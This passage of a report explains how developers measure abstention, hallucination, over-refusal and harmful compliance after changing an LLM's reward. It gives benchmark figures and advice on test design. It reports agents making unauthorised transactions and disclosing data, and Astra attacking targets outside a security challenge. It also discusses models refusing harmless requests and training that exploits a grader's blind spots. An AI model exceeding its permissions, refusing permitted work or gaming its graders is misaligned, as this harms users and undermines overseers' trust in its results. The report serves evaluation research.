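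| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosure | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Showing the older model the written policy more than halved the problem. Astra did better even without the policy, and adding it made little further difference. The penalties may have contributed to Astra's improvement, but OpenAI also changed many other things, including the pretraining data. The figures also don't include how many tasks the agents finished or how often they asked for approval unnecessarily, so some of the improvement could come from excessive caution.

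Astra still sometimes overstepped. The UK AI Security Institute gave it difficult security challenges in a simulated environment with internet access. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated, so these rates may not apply to real systems.

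Astra often asked the user for permission in these tests (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). A reward for asking therefore has to depend on whether the agent waits for the user to answer.

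## Measuring caution and willingness in the trained model

A developer who changes a reward wants to know whether the new model is better or just more cautious. Suppose it now abstains twice as often. Its confidence threshold for answering may have risen without any improvement in how well it judges its own answers, so it gives fewer answers and makes fewer errors. Or it may have become better at recognising questions it would get wrong, so it makes fewer errors for a given number of answers. A single score cannot distinguish these cases, and which of two models ranks higher can depend on the penalty used in the score.

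### Coverage and selective accuracy

Measuring abstention requires two metrics. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. The table shows three hypothetical models on the same 100 questions. The score is the number of correct answers minus λ times the number of wrong ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 4 |
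|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 18 | 10 | 90% | 80% | 54 | 0 |
| B | 55 | 5 | 40 | 60% | 92% | 50 | 35 |
| C | 72 | 8 | 20 | 80% | 90% | 64 | 40 |

Model A outscores model B by 54 to 50 when the error penalty λ is 1, but B outscores A by 35 to 0 when λ is 4. They tie at a λ of about 1.3, so the choice between them depends on how harmful an error is.

B could be A after training with a larger penalty. B then withholds 30 answers that A would have given, 17 of them right and 13 wrong. If A had instead abstained at random on 30 of the questions it answered, it would have withheld about 24 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and its selective accuracy would have stayed at 80%. B withholds more wrong answers than random abstention would, which shows that it has some ability to tell when it is likely to be wrong.

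The withheld answers also help show whether the model abstains at the right point. On average they had a 57% chance of being right, which is above the threshold for λ = 1 (50%) but well below the one for λ = 4 (80%). Selective accuracy alone cannot show this, because it averages easy questions with doubtful ones. He and colleagues note that an ideal policy's selective accuracy is the average chance of being right over all questions above the threshold, so it is usually higher than the threshold. For example, a model with a 55% chance of being right on half its questions and a 95% chance on the rest should answer everything at λ = 1, giving a selective accuracy of 75%.

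If the developer varies only the threshold, the operating points form a curve. RLEC traces such a curve with a single model, which answers less often but more accurately as the target in the prompt rises. A new reward improves the trade-off if it gives higher selective accuracy than the old curve at the same coverage.

Model C gives as many right answers as A and 10 fewer wrong ones, so it seems to be an improvement. But A may have been guessing blindly on 10 of the questions it got wrong. If it had abstained on just those, it would have matched C without knowing anything new. The developer needs A's whole curve to rule this out.

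### AA-Omniscience

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures abstention in leading models with a benchmark of difficult factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its first version. An automated agent wrote the 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

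Another language model sorts the responses into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, with a reference answer of 24.8. A reply of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect, while a reply that admits uncertainty counts as an abstention. If N is the number of questions, c the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones, then

accuracy = c / N

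score = 100 · (c − i) / N

hallucination rate = i / (N − c)

The score uses an error penalty of λ = 1. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to half of those questions, not that half of all its answers are false.

The rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 20/(20 + 30), or 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, the rate becomes 20/(20 + 10), or 67%, although it still gives only 20 wrong answers.

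When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth. GPT-5 at high effort tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate of 81% implies a score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, which implies a score of about −6.

By late 2026, scores were much higher, though on a revised set of questions. The table's figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Values marked "about" are calculated from the published, rounded figures. "Effort" is the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

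| Model and effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 | about 31 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | about 4.5% | 54 | about 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 | about −4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 | about 40 |

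The ranking of Fable 5.2 and Carbon reverses as the penalty λ rises, as it does for models A and B. Fable 5.2 leads clearly at λ = 1 and trails at λ = 4. The two tie at a λ of about 2.8, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 74%. Carbon's hallucination rate is nearly three times Argon's, but Carbon gives about 10 more right answers and 2.5 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Carbon is therefore a better choice than Argon unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 4.

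Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and ranks its accuracy second, behind Fable 5.2. If its accuracy lies between those of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, it answers between 12% and 20% of all questions incorrectly.

Models with nearly equal scores can behave very differently. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra on the earlier version of the benchmark. Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%, while GPT-6 Astra had 63% and 51%. With λ = 4, the scores would have been roughly 20 for Argon and −15 for GPT-6 Astra.

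Hallucination rates from the two versions are not comparable. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% within a month. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, but this should hardly affect a rate based only on questions the model fails to answer correctly. Something else probably changed too.

Some models appear to make a better trade-off between accuracy and errors than others. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The newer model therefore scores better whatever the penalty for errors. However, at a rate of 92%, GPT-5.6 Sol guesses on almost every question, including those it has almost no chance of getting right. Part of the improvement could come from abstaining on those questions, as in the step from model A to model C.

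The reward that a developer used can't be inferred from any of these figures. A high hallucination rate might result from a reward with no error penalty, a large penalty that normalisation cancelled, or a model that overestimates its chances. The instruction to answer only if confident adds uncertainty because it doesn't specify a confidence level. The clearest reason for care is that Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort, so a user can change the rate that much with a setting, without any further training.

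### Over-refusal and harmful compliance

Refusal also needs two measures, and each requires its own prompts: harmless requests for over-refusal and harmful ones for harmful compliance.

XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", and 200 harmful ones of similar form. OR-Bench has about 80,000 harmless prompts and a separate set of more than 600 harmful ones. Its harmless prompts were produced mostly automatically, with language models rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound suspicious and other models filtering the results.

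*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) audits 7.1 million responses from 21 open-weight models on these two benchmarks and two others, ToxiGen and BOLD. ToxiGen contains hateful and harmless statements about demographic groups, and BOLD contains mostly harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia. Llama 3.3 70B labelled each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer, and Qwen2.5 32B labelled them again as a check. The table gives some of the published rates, based on the Llama labels.

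| Model | OR-Bench: over-refusal | OR-Bench: harmful compliance | XSTest: over-refusal | XSTest: harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| Teuken 7B | 4.6% | 9.0% | 11.1% | 1.3% |

Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 are at opposite ends of a trade-off between over-refusal and harmful compliance, while Qwen2.5 does well on both measures and Airavata does badly on both. A model can therefore have a low over-refusal rate without a high rate of harmful compliance.

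The XSTest rates are probably too low. Each is a whole multiple of 1/450, which suggests the denominator was all 450 prompts instead of the 250 harmless or 200 harmful ones. If so, Llama 3 refused 7.6% of the harmless prompts, and DeepSeek-R1 complied with 28% of the harmful ones.

Even after this correction, the benchmarks give very different results. Airavata refuses far more harmless prompts than Teuken on OR-Bench but far fewer on XSTest. Its over-refusal rate is 50% on ToxiGen and 0.6% on BOLD. A developer who tested a new reward on only one of these benchmarks could reach the opposite conclusion from one who used another.

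In the published OR-Bench rates, models that refuse more harmless requests tend to comply with fewer harmful ones if Airavata is excluded. The correlation is then −0.40, though 20 models are too few to be sure. With Airavata included, it is −0.03, and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude from this that over-refusal and harmful compliance are almost unrelated. A correlation across models from different developers is also weak evidence of what happens when one developer changes a reward. There was a clear trade-off in the TARS experiments, which varied the mix of harmful and harmless prompts for the same starting model.

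The audit also reports that refusal habits are more stable within model families than between them, and attributes this to each developer's post-training. The evidence is weak, because over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 11.1% in Llama 3 8B to 3.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, and the difference between families was not statistically significant at the usual threshold in either test (p = 0.07 and 0.14).

Averages can hide uneven treatment of different groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people. Airavata's harmful compliance rate on ToxiGen was 4.2% overall, but 9.0% on prompts about mental disability. Comparing raw refusal rates between groups can also mislead when the share of harmful prompts differs between them. A model that refuses 10% of harmless and 90% of harmful prompts will refuse 66% of the prompts about a group if 70% of them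 are harmful, but 34% if 30% are. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by recalculating each group's rate with the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

The correlation between the two judges' rates was 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. On ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 8B had a harmful compliance rate of 0.11% according to the Llama judge and 1.12% according to the Qwen judge. Most disagreements were about responses that combined some help with a warning or partial disclaimer. One researcher reviewed 50 disputed XSTest responses and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. Since these add up to more than 50, the researcher presumably counted refusals and safe answers as the same label, so the review gives limited evidence about which judge is better.

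Small test sets can also miss serious failures. Many models in the audit complied with none of the harmful requests in XSTest, and their published margin of error is zero. But a model that complies with 1.5% of harmful requests would still comply with none of the 200 in the test about 5% of the time.

Developers publish their own refusal rates in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a release. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 0.04% of harmless requests with rich context. That is far below most OR-Bench rates, but the prompts differ too much to compare the results. To show with 95% confidence that over-refusal is below 0.04%, a developer would need about 7,500 harmless prompts with no refusals.

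Separate filters may also affect a product's refusal rate. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. If Fable declines a security task that Mythos accepts, the likely reason is the safeguards, not a difference in the reward. To measure a reward's effect, developers should therefore test the model without filters as well as the finished product.

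### What can distort the results

The most serious distortion occurs when the same grader scores the model in training and in testing. RL reinforces responses that the grader wrongly approves, and the test then counts them as successes. Suppose 10% of a model's responses to harmful requests are harmful and the grader catches nine in ten of these, for a measured rate of 9%. After training, 8% are harmful, but in forms that the grader catches only a quarter of the time. The measured rate falls from 9% to 2%, while the true rate falls only from 10% to 8%.

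Using another grader from the same model family may not be enough, since related models can share blind spots. In the audit, the judge that was ten times more lenient towards Llama 3.1 8B was also a Llama model. Jackson and colleagues originally chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader for AA-Omniscience because it agreed best with people. Such bias has less room to operate when answers are short and have a known reference, and it is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 4% and 50%. Models may also learn to please AI graders in general. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects this of GPT-6.2 Astra, though that is a commentator's impression and not a measurement.

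Keyword detection takes little compute but is particularly unreliable after the reward changes. A program that searches for "I can't help" counts a response as a refusal even if dangerous instructions follow that phrase. It also misses a refusal that begins with sympathy and offers a safer alternative. Safe-completion training encourages that style of refusal, so the keyword count could fall sharply even if the model withholds as much as before.

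A benchmark of artificial borderline prompts exaggerates how often most users will notice a change in refusals. Suppose a model refuses 10% of borderline prompts and 0.01% of ordinary ones, and that one harmless request in 1,000 is borderline. It then wrongly refuses 0.02% of all harmless requests. Halving over-refusal on the benchmark would lower this only to 0.015%. The same change would be obvious to a security researcher, half of whose requests may sound suspicious. Developers therefore need a sample of real requests from the intended users alongside the benchmark.

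The labels on these prompts are also disputable. Models filtered the OR-Bench prompts, so some prompts labeled harmless may deserve a careful or partial answer, and a model that declines them will look worse than it should.

Public test questions can also leak into training data. Artificial Analysis checks for this by comparing models' scores on public and private questions. Across 86 models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so there is no sign that models have learned the public questions. XSTest has been public since 2023, and a developer could easily train on similar prompts, deliberately or not.

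Finally, test conditions may differ from ordinary use. People seldom tell a chatbot that abstaining is better than being wrong, so a model may guess more for them than it does on AA-Omniscience. In the audit, each model generated the most probable token at every step. This makes the results repeatable but can miss a harmful response that the model would give one time in fifty. A test that samples several responses per prompt would catch more of these.

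### Testing a changed reward

To isolate the effect of a reward, the developer should start every run from the same SFT model and use the same prompts, number of updates and KL coefficient. The developer should also decide in advance how to choose which checkpoint to test. In Mohamadi and colleagues' logic experiment, abstention on easy puzzles rose steeply before falling again, so the result of a comparison could have depended heavily on which checkpoint was tested.

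Each setting needs several training runs with different random seeds. Suppose selective accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs that differ only in seed. With three runs per reward, the standard error of the difference is 3 · √(2/3), or about 2.4 points, and the mean accuracies would have to differ by nearly 7 points for the difference to be statistically significant. With ten runs each, a difference of about 3 points would be enough. Testing one model on more questions does not remove this variation between runs.

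The developer should then train with several weights under both the old and the new reward. A single comparison could show a difference that changing λ alone would also have produced. For abstention, the sweep might use error penalties of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. For refusal, it could vary the weight on safety or the share of harmful training prompts. Five weights, two rewards and three seeds require 30 runs, so it makes sense to start with a small model and then repeat the most promising settings at full size.

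The results form two curves, one for each reward. The new reward's curve has to beat both the old models and any mixture of them. If a developer sent a random half of questions to model A and the rest to model B, the system would get 63.5% right and 11.5% wrong. A new model that got 64% right and 11% wrong would barely improve on that, but getting only 7% wrong with the same 64% right would be a clear improvement. The same comparison works for over-refusal and harmful compliance.

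The graders in the final test should come from a different model family and should have played no part in training or in choosing the checkpoint. People should also label a random sample of responses, including some that the grader approved. Suppose a grader flags 100 of 5,000 responses to harmful requests, and people confirm that all 100 are harmful. They then check a random 200 of the other 4,900 and find that 4 are harmful. At that 2% rate, the grader missed about 98 harmful responses, so the true rate of harmful compliance is about 4%, rather than the 2% found by checking only the flagged responses.

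The test should cover the prompts and effort settings that users will have, with and without an invitation to abstain. The developer should keep some questions unused until the end, and should decide before seeing the results how many extra abstentions or refusals are worth one avoided error or harmful response. Publishing the raw counts of right, wrong, abstained, refused and harmful responses lets others apply their own penalty.
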